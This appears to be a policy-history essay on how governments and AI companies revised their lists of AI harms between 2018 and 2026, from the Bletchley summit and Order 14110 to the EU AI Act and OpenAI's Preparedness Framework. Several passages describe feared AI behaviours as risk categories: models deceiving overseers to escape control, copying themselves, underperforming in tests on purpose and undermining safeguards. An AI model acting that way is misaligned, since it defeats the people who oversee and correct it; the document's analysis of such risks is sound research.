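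Extreme risks had been marginal in earlier British documents. In 2018 a House of Lords committee considered superintelligent machines and concluded that the real risks were "far more mundane". According to Ritchie and colleagues, the committee prioritised algorithmic bias, data protection and the market power of large technology companies. The national AI strategy of 2021 had similar priorities, although a section near the end proposed work on catastrophic risks.

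The UK government published its white paper on AI regulation on 29 March 2023, a week after the date on the pause letter. In October it published a discussion paper, *Frontier AI*, to prepare for an international summit at Bletchley Park.

| | White paper, March | Discussion paper, October |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Uses of AI across the economy | The most capable general-purpose models |
| Main groups of harms | Human rights, safety, fairness, privacy and agency, societal well-being, security | Societal harms, misuse, loss of control |
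| Biological weapons | AI "biosecurity risks" as a brief example of an unlikely danger | First topic under misuse |
| Loss of control or extinction | Another brief example of an unlikely danger | One of the three main headings |
| Bias | The main example under fairness | A topic under societal harms |
| Privacy | In the name of a group | No heading of its own |
| Status | Proposed government policy | Expressly not government policy |

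The two documents differ partly because they had different purposes. Ministers wrote the white paper to tell existing regulators how to handle AI. Those regulators already dealt with matters such as unfair lending and misuse of data, but none was responsible for superintelligence.

In its October paper, the UK government was also more doubtful about the new harms than Sunak's speech might suggest. On biological weapons, it reported that AI models could already give laboratory instructions and help correct failed experiments. But it judged that the models' effect on the risk was still limited, and noted that studies had not yet checked whether the models helped more than a web search.

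The paper describes two routes to loss of control. People might hand over more and more decisions because AI is cheaper or better at them, until taking the decisions back becomes too difficult. Alternatively, an AI system might act to reduce human control, which would require both a disposition to do so and the ability to overcome people's countermeasures. The paper calls such a catastrophe "hypothetical and hotly disputed", and states that no system of the time could survive, copy itself and adapt on the internet without help.

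The paper covers the older harms first. Its section on societal harms discusses unreliable information, disruption to jobs, and bias, with recruitment, lending and healthcare as examples. It suggests that discrimination caused by a biased model is "a kind of alignment problem", because the developers did not intend it. This wording connects an old harm to the newer worry about AI that pursues the wrong goals, and presents discrimination as a technical fault rather than a legal wrong.

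The government chose a narrower scope for the summit itself, limiting it to misuse and loss of control. According to *AI Safety Summit* (2023), the UK government's introduction for participants and the public, it left misinformation, discrimination and mass automation to other international processes and to national ones, including the work it had announced in the March white paper. The government had therefore not dropped discrimination, even though the subject was in the white paper and not in the summit programme.

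One government team's history shows the change more clearly than either paper. In spring 2023 the government announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce, mainly to build Britain's own AI capabilities and encourage safe adoption of the technology. In June it shifted the team's focus towards safety and appointed Ian Hogarth, an investor who had signed the pause letter, to lead it. The team later became the Frontier AI Taskforce and, in November, the AI Safety Institute.

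In *Generative AI, generating crisis*, Cheung (2025) argues that a sense of crisis caused the shift. The release of well-known generative models in late 2022 and early 2023 led to widespread talk of "existential threats". Policymakers came to see AI as a threat to a public interest shared by all humanity, and the UK changed its approach to governing AI. Cheung emphasises the role of ideas and treats the power to define the problem as a distinct kind of power over digital policy.

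The dates support part of this account. The white paper was written with knowledge of ChatGPT, but it called regulating the models behind it "premature" and gave little attention to extreme risks. ChatGPT's launch was therefore not enough on its own to move those risks up the British list. Between March and October, the two letters were published, the heads of three AI companies discussed existential risk with Sunak at a meeting in May, and more evidence emerged of what GPT-4 could do. These events came so close together that it is hard to separate the effect of the idea from the effect of the technology.

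Officials had also started work before the extinction statement. The Government Office for Science (GO-Science, 2023) researched its own paper on frontier AI between April and September, consulting more than 50 experts. The government's wording on biological weapons could not have come from the statement or the pause letter, because neither describes AI helping anyone to make such weapons. A likelier source is the work on "frontier AI regulation", in which researchers were warning by the summer of 2023 about models that could assist biological attacks and cyberattacks. Anderljung, who led the best-known paper on the subject, also co-wrote *From Turing to Tomorrow* with two others, so that history is partly an insider's account. The government could also draw on secret information, and one of the October reports used intelligence assessments, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister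 calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously*.

British law changed much less than the British list. Sunak said that the UK would "not rush to regulate", and asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. Peter Kyle, the opposition's technology spokesman, complained that Sunak had warned of risks that could end "our way of life" and then declined to regulate quickly. In February 2024 the government accepted that every country would eventually want binding rules for the most capable models, but kept its existing approach for the time being.

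Leslie, Ashurst and colleagues criticise the same gap in the international initiatives of that autumn, in which officials described a turning point in history and then produced voluntary commitments, non-binding codes and institutes with few powers. The British government had written in its introduction to the summit that "we are at a crossroads in human history". Sunak risked little by mentioning extinction in a speech, while a licensing law would have brought him into conflict with the companies he hoped to attract.

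### Order 14110, Harris and the Bletchley Declaration

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, two days before the summit. It contained the most detailed American list so far, and it made safety and security the first of eight principles. The order does not mention extinction. It deals with the severe risks through its definition of a "dual-use foundation model", a large general-purpose model that could seriously threaten national security, the economy or public health. The definition gives three examples of what such a model might do:

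- make it much easier for non-experts to design, produce, acquire or use CBRN weapons
- enable powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting weaknesses in software
- escape human control or oversight through deception

Developers had to tell the government when they trained such models and share the results of their safety tests. Until officials set a better threshold, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, more than any developer had used at the time. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower. Biden's officials evidently considered even a fairly small model dangerous if it specialised in biology.

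The older harms had whole sections of their own.

| Subject | What Biden ordered |
|---|---|
| Discrimination | A Justice Department report on AI in sentencing, bail, parole, policing and forensic work; guidance on hiring by federal contractors, tenant screening, and advertisements for housing and credit; checks for bias in public benefits |
| Privacy | A review of the personal data that agencies buy from commercial brokers; guidelines for judging methods that hide individuals within a dataset; funding for research on privacy technology |
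| Labour | A report on AI's effects on the job market; a study of support for workers who lose their jobs; principles for employers on displacement, job quality and the monitoring of staff |

These measures continued the Obama administration's work on big data and hiring. Agencies could often use existing civil rights, housing or employment law, so Biden could give them specific tasks with deadlines. The government had much less experience with models that might deceive their operators, and on that subject the order mostly required companies to report.

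On 1 November, the day the summit opened, US vice-president Kamala Harris challenged its emphasis in a speech at the American embassy in London. She accepted that AI might enable huge cyberattacks or help create biological weapons that could kill millions, and that people called these threats existential. She then described harms that were already happening: an older man losing his health cover because of a faulty algorithm, an abusive partner threatening a woman with explicit deepfakes, and a young father going to prison because biased facial recognition had misidentified him. After each case she asked whether this was not existential for the person or family concerned, and later asked the same about disinformation and democracy.

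Harris used the loss of health cover, which is not an existential risk in the usual sense, to argue that "AI safety" should include threats to individuals, communities and institutions as well as threats to humanity. Her speech challenged the scope of the British summit more than that of the order her own administration had just issued, which covered both kinds of harm.

The Bletchley Declaration, published the same day, had 29 signatories, including China, the United States and the European Union. It starts with the standard list of the late 2010s, including fairness, accountability, privacy, transparency and the reduction of bias. It then warns about frontier AI, citing deliberate misuse and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The signatories were especially concerned about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation. Their strongest phrase was "serious,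 even catastrophic, harm", and they did not mention extinction. Some of the summit's discussions went further than the declaration. One roundtable was about loss of control, and the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023 roundtable chairs' summaries* (2023) record the concern that nobody can withdraw a dangerous open model once its developer has released it.

| Text, 2023 | Loss of control or extinction | Biological or chemical weapons | Cyberattack | Discrimination | Privacy | Job loss | Misinformation |
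|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March | Yes | No | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Extinction statement, May | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Von der Leyen on AI, September | Yes | No | No | No | No | Briefly | No |
| Sunak, October | Yes | Yes | Yes | Briefly | No | No | Yes |
| UK discussion paper, October | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Briefly | Yes | Yes |
| Order 14110, October | In a definition | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
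| Bletchley Declaration, November | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

The older harms are missing mainly from the short texts, as expected if the public agenda has limited room. The discussion paper and the order were long enough to include both older and newer harms. But length does not fully explain the omissions, because Sunak's speech left out privacy even though it was long enough to discuss quantum computers and benefit fraud.

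### The twelve risks in the NIST profile

Order 14110 also led to a longer list. Biden told the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency for technical standards, to write a guide to the risks of generative AI. NIST published it in July 2024, with twelve risks in alphabetical order:

1. **CBRN information or capabilities:** easier access to knowledge useful for such weapons
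2. **Confabulation:** false statements that a model presents with confidence
3. **Dangerous, violent or hateful content:** including encouragement of self-harm
4. **Data privacy:** leaks or unauthorised use of personal information
5. **Environmental impacts:** the resources needed to train and run models
6. **Harmful bias or homogenisation:** unequal performance across groups, and outputs that become too alike
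7. **Human-AI configuration:** excessive trust in a system, or emotional attachment to it
8. **Information integrity:** large-scale misinformation and disinformation
9. **Information security:** help for hackers, and attacks on the models themselves
10. **Intellectual property:** copying of protected work
11. **Obscene, degrading or abusive content:** including sexual images of children and of adults who have not consented
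12. **Value chain and component integration:** faults in data or software from other suppliers that are hard to trace

The list is alphabetical, so CBRN's place at the top doesn't indicate its priority. Loss of control has no entry, even though the order that commissioned the guide had mentioned models that evade oversight. NIST explained that it had limited the list to risks with existing evidence and left out speculative ones that might arise from more advanced systems. Job loss has no entry either. The guide is for organisations that manage their own AI systems, and a single company can test a chatbot for false answers more easily than it can measure the chatbot's effect on national employment.

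### How the AI Act gained a category of systemic risk

The European Union put the new harms into law. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) reports that ChatGPT's popularity surprised EU legislators in 2023. That surprise does not fully explain why the Act came to cover general-purpose models. The Council, which represents national governments, adopted a position that included general-purpose AI on 6 December 2022, six days after ChatGPT's release, so the drafting had clearly begun earlier.

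In June 2023 the European Parliament proposed that developers of foundation models should reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law. This was the standard European list of harms, applied to a new kind of product. Ritchie and colleagues describe how negotiators then became concerned that a few models trained with enormous computing power could affect the whole market. In November, France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules for these models and preferred codes of conduct. Under the compromise agreed in December, all general-purpose models would face duties such as documentation, with some exemptions for open models, and models with "systemic risk" would face additional duties.

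The Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models. The risk must be able to spread widely through products built on these models, and it must have a significant effect on the EU market, because of the models' reach or because of harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The law presumes that a model is this capable if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it, a tenth of the main American threshold. The developer of such a model must test it, including by attacking it as a hostile user would. It must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

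An explanatory passage at the start of the Act lists particular dangers that the definition leaves out, including CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, interference with critical infrastructure, models that copy themselves, discrimination, disinformation and loss of privacy. Its wording on misuse and control matches the Bletchley Declaration almost exactly. Much of the rest closely follows a code of conduct that the G7 countries had published two days before the declaration. The June proposal had contained none of these phrases, so they probably came from the international texts of that autumn. There was also a more direct link to campaigners. A biographical note in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act* credits Uuk, who leads European policy at the Future of Life Institute, with helping to shape the provisions on systemic risk.

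*Taxonomy to Regulation* (2024), an analysis of AI's political risks, calls the separate class for general-purpose models a welcome but incomplete solution, arguing that a law with loopholes was better than no agreement. The Act added this class to the tiers of the 2021 proposal and kept the rules for hiring, credit and policing. Discrimination now appeared twice, as a harm from particular uses and as a systemic risk of the largest models.

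### What EU documents and the press discussed

In *Post-GPT Policy*, Kajava, Öhman and colleagues (2025) looked beyond speeches and laws to a wider collection of EU policy documents and media articles. They studied how discussion of risk shifted around the rise of ChatGPT and the introduction of the AI Act, combining close reading with guided topic modelling. The software for this method converts passages into numbers that represent their meaning, groups similar passages and picks out each group's typical words. Researchers guide it by supplying some starting words for subjects that interest them. People then read the material to check what the groups mean.

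Kajava and colleagues found an emphasis on four subjects: cybersecurity, the unequal distribution of computing power between regions, education and AI literacy, and what happens when risks occur at a large scale. Extinction was not among them, which suggests that most of the discussion was about subjects other than the harm von der Leyen chose. The documents may still have mentioned extinction, since a subject can dominate one speech and take up little of a large collection. The concern with scale is closer to the Act's idea of systemic risk, in which a fault in one model spreads to many products, than to extinction.

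*Uncovering AI Governance Themes in EU Policies using BERTopic and Thematic Analysis* (Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar method to eight EU documents from 2019 to 2025 and found that attention moved from ethics in general towards legal duties and enforcement. Risk and data protection remained prominent throughout, while the environment and the future of work received less attention over time. But the earlier documents were all advice from the High-Level Expert Group, and the later ones were the Act and the guidelines and code of practice for applying it. There is little reason to discuss the future of work in legal texts of this kind, so part of the decline probably comes from comparing different kinds of document.

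## What did governments drop or rename in 2024 and 2025?

Governments were still adding detail to their lists in May 2024, when ministers in Seoul described biological weapons and uncontrollable AI more precisely than the Bletchley Declaration had. In February 2025 the Paris summit's statement left out both dangers, and the United States and Britain refused to sign it. Three days later Britain removed the word "safety" from its AI institute's name and dropped bias as a subject of the institute's work. In July the White House recommended that NIST delete three subjects from its main guide to AI risk.

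### From Bletchley to Seoul and Paris

The Seoul summit produced a short declaration by the leaders of ten countries and the European Union, an annex on safety research, and a longer statement by ministers from 27 countries and the EU. All three texts appear in the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The leaders named almost no harms, but the ministers gave two examples of severe risk. A model might give meaningful help to non-state groups seeking chemical or biological weapons, or it might evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or by copying itself and adapting without permission.

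The corresponding phrases in the UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) are "biotechnology" and "issues of control". The Seoul wording describes things a laboratory can test for, as the capability explanation predicts. The ministers also planned to work with companies and others to identify the thresholds at which such risks become severe, and hoped to have proposals ready for the next summit. China signed the Bletchley declaration but not the Seoul statement.

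France hosted the next summit and called it the AI Action Summit. Fifty-eight countries, including China, supported the final statement, as did the EU and the African Union Commission (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025).

| Harm | Bletchley, November 2023 | Seoul ministers, May 2024 | Paris, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological or chemical weapons | Concern about biotechnology | Yes, in detail | No |
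| Loss of control | Yes | Yes, in detail | No |
| Cyberattack | Yes | No | No |
| Misinformation | Yes | No | "Information integrity" |
| Discrimination | Fairness and bias | Fair sharing of benefits | Inequality and gender equality |
| Privacy | Yes | Yes | No |
| Job loss | No | Retraining only | Effects on work and labour markets |
| Environment | No | Energy and resource use | Energy and sustainability |
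| Concentration of power | No | No | Market concentration |

The Paris signatories replaced the severe risks with economic and environmental ones. They also did not name privacy or bias, so their list was not a return to the standard one of 2019. They praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits for advancing cooperation on safety but did not mention the risks the earlier signatories had feared.

RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, describes the same change in the programme. Organisations working on security threats presented their work in nearby hotels because the official summit had no place for it. From the opening address onwards, speakers told delegates that they could dismiss existential risk as science fiction. Discussion of present harms was also muted, so the time apparently went to investment more than to discrimination or privacy.

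### Why the United States and Britain did not sign

The United States gave no reasons, according to the Law Gazette. RUSI cites a report in *The Times* that American officials had insisted on a text that did not mention existential risk, the environmental effects of AI or the United Nations. The published statement omits existential risk but discusses energy at some length and cites the UN several times. If the report is right, the French organisers met only one of the three conditions, and they may have had their own reasons for doing so. Observers also speculated that the new administration disliked the language on diversity and inclusion.

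Britain had almost the opposite complaint. In a letter to a member of the House of Lords, Twycross (2025), a government minister, wrote that Britain agreed with much of the declaration, but ministers thought it lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not "sufficiently address harder questions around national security". Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI, said in the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* that he found it hard to pinpoint anything in the text that the government disagreed with, which makes sense because the objection was to something missing. Downing Street denied following the American lead, according to BusinessCloud, and Britain signed separate agreements at the summit on sustainability and cybersecurity.

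### The dangers in Vance's speech

JD Vance, the new US vice-president, told the summit on 11 February that he had come to talk about AI opportunity and not AI safety. He still named a good many dangers in about fifteen minutes. In the transcript, Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), they come roughly in this order:

1. excessive regulation, which could "kill a transformative industry"
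2. large companies that use AI to censor people or control their thoughts
3. established companies that ask for safety rules in order to keep out competitors
4. ideological bias, such as image generators that depicted George Washington as black
5. authoritarian governments that steal AI and use it for surveillance, propaganda and military intelligence

Some of these concerns had been raised before. In 2019 Boris Johnson warned the UN about surveillance by authoritarian states, and the Paris statement, which Vance's government declined to sign, included worry about a few dominant companies. Vance rejected two other entries on the older lists. He said that AI would "never replace human beings" at work, and he spoke of "so-called misinformation" when criticising European rules on online content. Near the end he conceded that not all concerns about safety should be dropped.

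Vance's use of "bias" was the sharpest change in wording. In November 2023 his predecessor, Kamala Harris, had used the word for facial recognition that led to a man's wrongful imprisonment. Vance used it to describe software whose developers had, in his view, pushed a social agenda. Because the word appears in both speeches, a reader who searched for it might wrongly conclude that Harris's concern had survived.

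### Two institutes lose the word "safety"

Peter Kyle, who had criticised Sunak while in opposition, was Britain's technology secretary by 2025. On 14 February he announced at the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. The UK Government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* (2025) lists the institute's concerns as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and announces a new team on criminal misuse. It also says the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Sunak had included bias among the harms the institute would study, so the government was dropping a harm it had previously named.

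Kyle also insisted that the institute's work would not change, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. Ten days later, in a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that other parts of his department dealt with bias, for example through a competition that funds remedies for discrimination. Work on bias had moved from the institute to another office with a smaller audience.

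The Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, objected to the new name on different grounds in *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025). "Security" usually implies an attacker, and every harm on the new list has a culprit, but a model could fail while running a power grid without anyone intending harm. The center compared focusing on attackers to worrying about who is flying a plane and ignoring whether the plane is sound. Kyle partly answered the objection in his letter, accepting that future risks may come "from the models themselves" and that the country must not ignore them. Loss of control therefore stayed within the institute's remit, though the announcement had not mentioned it.

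Smaller edits to the institute's public pages went further than the announcement. Rachovitsa, in *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety*, found that the edits replaced "societal impacts" with "societal resilience" and removed references to unequal outcomes and harm to individual welfare. "Resilience" emphasizes how well society copes more than what the technology does to people.

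The U.S. AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) on 3 June 2025. It stayed within NIST, and NIST (2025) described it as industry's main point of contact in government for testing commercial AI. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick complained that national security had been used as a cover for censorship and regulation, but he told the center to evaluate "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) reports that work on evaluations and guidance would continue. MacKenzie, writing for an advocacy group in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, welcomed this as a continuation of the old mission under a new name.

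Rachovitsa argues that "demonstrable" makes social and psychological harms sound hypothetical, although people have already documented many of them. NIST's generative AI profile of July 2024 supports her, because it covered only risks with existing evidence and included both harmful bias and CBRN. A year later, the same requirement for evidence produced a list with only the security risks. Rachovitsa also reports that NIST told partner scientists to remove "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of them.

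### What the Action Plan told NIST to delete

The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025, proposes the most explicit deletion of the decade. It recommends that NIST revise its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations, first issued in January 2023, to "eliminate references to misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change". The stated aim is to protect free speech and keep "social engineering agendas" out of the AI that the government buys.

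These words covered less of NIST's guidance than the instruction might suggest. The framework asks organisations to prioritise diversity in the teams that manage AI risk. It separately lists managing harmful bias as a characteristic of a trustworthy system, and the plan did not ask NIST to delete that. Misinformation is more prominent in the 2024 profile, which covers it under "information integrity" and also has an entry on AI's environmental impacts. NIST could follow the instruction in full and still tell a bank to check whether its software treats groups unequally.

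The White House also continued to worry about false content. Paul Hastings' *White House Releases AI Action Plan*, a law firm's summary, notes that the plan treats malicious deepfakes as a growing threat to individuals and the courts, because people could fabricate evidence. The concern remained where a judge or a victim could identify a particular fake. The administration wanted to remove the word "misinformation", which Republicans associated with government pressure on social media companies.

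The plan set no date for the revision. NIST acted sooner on a related instruction, to check Chinese models for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's positions. In September 2025, CAISI published an evaluation of the performance, cost and security of DeepSeek's models. It also counted how often the models repeated "inaccurate and misleading" party narratives, which amounts to testing for a foreign government's misinformation without calling it that. DeepSeek's models repeated these narratives about four times as often as the American models used for comparison.

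### Did the change of government cause this?

Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, the day he took office. The change of government is enough to explain the decision, and no other explanation is nearly as good. The Republican Party had promised the repeal in its July 2024 platform, where it accused the order of imposing left-wing ideas on AI. The only change in the models or the record of incidents since the previous day was DeepSeek's release of R1, a powerful reasoning model. That release cannot have been the reason, because the party had promised the repeal six months earlier.

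Words that one party associated with the other disappeared first, while related duties often remained. The Action Plan calls for officials to evaluate whether frontier models could help with cyberattacks or CBRN weapons, two of the three dangers in the repealed order's definition of a dual-use model. It also calls for research on controlling AI systems. The new administration could easily have cut these items if it had only wanted a shorter list.

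American politicians had not always divided this way over AI. For *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) surveyed 129 state legislators from 44 states in late 2021 and early 2022, and studied debates over AI laws in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. They found broad support from both parties at first. The survey's response rate was only about 2%, though the sample resembled the full population of legislators fairly closely. AI was new enough that neither party had an established position on it, and sponsors could avoid more divisive subjects by presenting a bill as, say, a matter of insurance pricing. That became harder as people tied AI to issues on which the parties already disagreed. If this account is right, the 2024 election mattered because "bias" and "misinformation" had by then become partisan terms. If the president had changed while the parties still broadly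 agreed on AI, the lists might have changed much less.

In Britain, Labour replaced Sunak's Conservatives in July 2024, four months before the American vote, and kept the institute's name for another seven months. If the new government had wanted bias off the list, it could have removed it in its first week. Rachovitsa sees the later change as alignment with Washington, and the timing supports her view, since the announcement came less than four weeks after Trump's inauguration. The disclaimer was also probably written with American readers in mind, because it mentions "freedom of speech", which had not been prominent in the institute's work but was central to Vance's complaint.

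Other evidence suggests that the change did not start in Washington. Sunak's government had already kept discrimination out of the Bletchley programme in 2023, so the narrowing began before either election. Kyle also cited a clear rise over 18 months in the AI capabilities most relevant to national security. That could explain more work on weapons and hacking, but not why an institute with a large budget would publicly renounce work on bias, which had not become less common. Most likely, British officials had long preferred a security institute, and the new American government made it a convenient time to say so.

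*The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* tested a related idea on older material. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) coded 25 American texts from government, technical organisations and the press. They separated a language of threat, with a named enemy and calls for exceptional measures, from a language of risk, in which officials manage possible harms through ordinary regulation. Two of the texts differ sharply:

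| Share of all coded passages | Order 14110, 2023 | National Security Commission on AI, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Militarisation | 1.6% | 10.7% |
| Regulation | 20.3% | 3.3% |

The commission, which advised the president and Congress, referred to China 696 times. Most of the threat-based texts date from Trump's first term and most of the risk-based ones from Biden's. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells rightly call the result inconclusive on whether the change of government caused this difference. The kind of institution explains the texts at least as well as the party in power does. A body set up to study national security will write about enemies whoever is president, and one of Trump's own orders, from 2020, used mostly the language of risk.

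### China's two frameworks

China, by comparison, had no change of government. Its cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published an AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024 and version 2.0 a year later.

The 2024 edition divides risks into those inherent in the technology, such as biased models, poisoned data and hidden backdoors, and those that arise in use. The second group includes cyberattacks, crime, the misuse of AI for weapons of mass destruction, and "cognitive" risks such as propaganda. The edition already mentions that AI might one day gather resources, copy itself and try to take control from humans, but only at the end of the section on ethics.

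Version 2.0 adds a third group of harms for the wider consequences of using AI, including job disruption, the demand for resources and emotional dependence on humanlike chatbots. It keeps discrimination, gives more prominence to weapons knowledge and makes preventing loss of control one of its governing principles. Nothing in the technology required governments to choose between social and severe harms. In the same year that Washington and London were cutting social harms from their lists, Beijing added several and gave more weight to severe ones.

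The comparison is limited because Chinese has one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security, so the British renaming would be hard even to translate. Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, studied what such shared words mean in EU, American and Chinese policy texts from 2023 to 2025. They linked words that occurred within 15 words of each other more often than chance would predict, then identified the terms with the most links and those closest to "safety".

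| | Most connected term | Terms closest to "safety" |
|---|---|---|
| EU | High risk | Health, security |
| United States | Risk | Robustness, reliability |
| China | *Anquan* | Stability, testing |

The EU texts associate "safety" with certified products, the American texts treat it as a property engineers can improve, and the Chinese texts associate it with social order. Guo and Zhang conclude that the three governments regulate different things under the same names. Distances between words are limited evidence for such a strong claim, but they are a good reason not to count "safety" as one shared entry on three lists. Guo and Zhang also combine three years of texts, including order 14110, so their American result mixes Biden's vocabulary with Trump's and cannot show how it changed between the two administrations.

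### What changed again in 2026

In 2026 the Trump administration moved back towards checking models before release. An executive order in June called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release, and explicitly ruled out any licensing requirement. Yet on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October analysis in *Lawfare*, a journal of law and national security, called the result a licensing system in practice.

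On 29 September companies and Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year.

The president who had repealed Biden's reporting rules was still in office, so a change of government cannot explain this turn. The turn also confirms that severe risks had never really left the American agenda, even while officials avoided the word "safety". Both measures concern the companies that build the most capable models rather than hiring software or biased sentencing.

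Britain kept the name AI Security Institute. By mid-2026 the institute was part of the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister, and described its mission as a scientific understanding of "the risks posed by advanced AI", a phrase broad enough to include harms without an attacker. The US government changed its vocabulary again on the day of the accord, when a second executive order required federal agencies to call all AI "Super Intelligence", according to the law firm Arnold & Porter. Sunak had used that term three years earlier for AI that humanity might completely lose control of.

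## How did AI companies revise their own lists?

On 15 April 2025, OpenAI dropped persuasion from the list of dangers it tests its most capable models for. Five months later, Google DeepMind added "harmful manipulation", nearly the same harm, to its list. The two companies were building similar products with similar technology, so the difference probably came from how each decided what to list.

### OpenAI's lists of 2023 and 2025

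OpenAI (2023) published the first version of its frontier safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, on 18 December 2023. It tracked four categories of catastrophic risk: cybersecurity, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats, persuasion, and model autonomy. Other parts of OpenAI's safety work covered bias and false answers. OpenAI graded the risk in each category from low to critical, and promised to release only models that scored medium or below with safeguards in place.

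OpenAI graded models' persuasiveness by comparing them with human persuaders. A low-risk model was about as convincing as a poor article, and a medium-risk one matched a typical newspaper opinion piece. A high-risk model would be as influential as someone who could change a whole country's mind, which could affect elections. A critical one could persuade almost anyone to act against their own interests. OpenAI also worried that a model could produce strong persuasion for almost nothing, when it takes people a lot of effort.

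The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two lists. OpenAI tests for the "tracked categories" before major releases and prepares safeguards for them. The "research categories" are possible sources of severe harm that OpenAI does not yet understand or measure well enough to track, or that could weaken its safeguards against the tracked risks.

| Subject | December 2023 | April 2025 |
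|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Tracked | Tracked |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Tracked, within CBRN | Tracked |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Tracked, within CBRN | Research |
| Persuasion | Tracked | On neither list |
| AI that speeds up AI research | Tracked, within model autonomy | Tracked, as "AI self-improvement" |
| AI that copies itself or carries out long tasks undirected | Tracked, within model autonomy | Research |
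| AI that underperforms in tests on purpose | No category | Research |
| AI that undermines its safeguards | No category | Research |

Self-improvement is a technical name for one route to loss of control. OpenAI reasons that if AI systems did AI research, new abilities could appear faster than people could check them, until the company could no longer be sure of controlling its own models. It set the high threshold at the equivalent of giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024, and the critical threshold at fully automated research. Like the wording that ministers agreed on in Seoul, these thresholds fit the capability explanation.

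OpenAI also stopped listing "unknown unknowns". In 2023 it had called its categories "almost certainly not exhaustive" and promised to search continuously for new ones. In 2025 it promised only to review the categories periodically or when it learned something significant.

### Why OpenAI dropped persuasion

OpenAI tracks a capability if the risk it creates meets five criteria, which it based partly on a framework from Meta:

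1. **Plausible:** there is an identifiable path from the AI capability to a severe harm.
2. **Measurable:** tests exist, or OpenAI can build them, that closely track the potential for that harm.
3. **Severe:** the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost hundreds of billions of dollars.
4. **Net new:** people could not cause the harm at that scale, at that cost or with those skills using the tools of 2021.
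5. **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to put it right.

OpenAI wrote that persuasion did not fit the criteria but did not say which ones it failed. Persuasion arguably meets the fourth, because the original concern was that AI could persuade people more cheaply than any human campaign could. It is less likely to meet the third, because a manipulated election could badly damage a democracy without killing thousands of people or causing a calculable economic loss. It may also fail the fifth, since propaganda usually works slowly and opponents have time to answer it.

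OpenAI also argued that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions, such as standards for labelling where digital content came from. According to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company would handle persuasion through its published rules for how models should behave, limits on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Persuasion had therefore moved to another kind of company document, much as Britain's work on bias had moved to another office.

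Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that OpenAI would stop assessing models for persuasion before release and would instead monitor how people used them afterwards. In 2023 OpenAI had counted tests of deception and social engineering (tricking people into giving access or information) under persuasion, but in 2025 it listed deception under undermining safeguards, and social engineering under long tasks that a model carries out without direction. The framework still covered models that might deceive the people overseeing them, but no longer covered models that might mislead voters.

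Several critics thought this was a mistake. Oren Etzioni, the founder of an organisation that offers tools against AI-manipulated content, told Goldman and Kahn that models were becoming more persuasive, and wondered whether OpenAI was simply chasing revenue. Courtney Radsch, a senior fellow at the Brookings Institution, said the decision ignored context, because persuasion might be extremely dangerous to children or people in authoritarian states. An AI safety researcher who asked not to be named defended the change, saying that persuasion was hard to evaluate before release and vaguer than help with a chemical attack or hacking.

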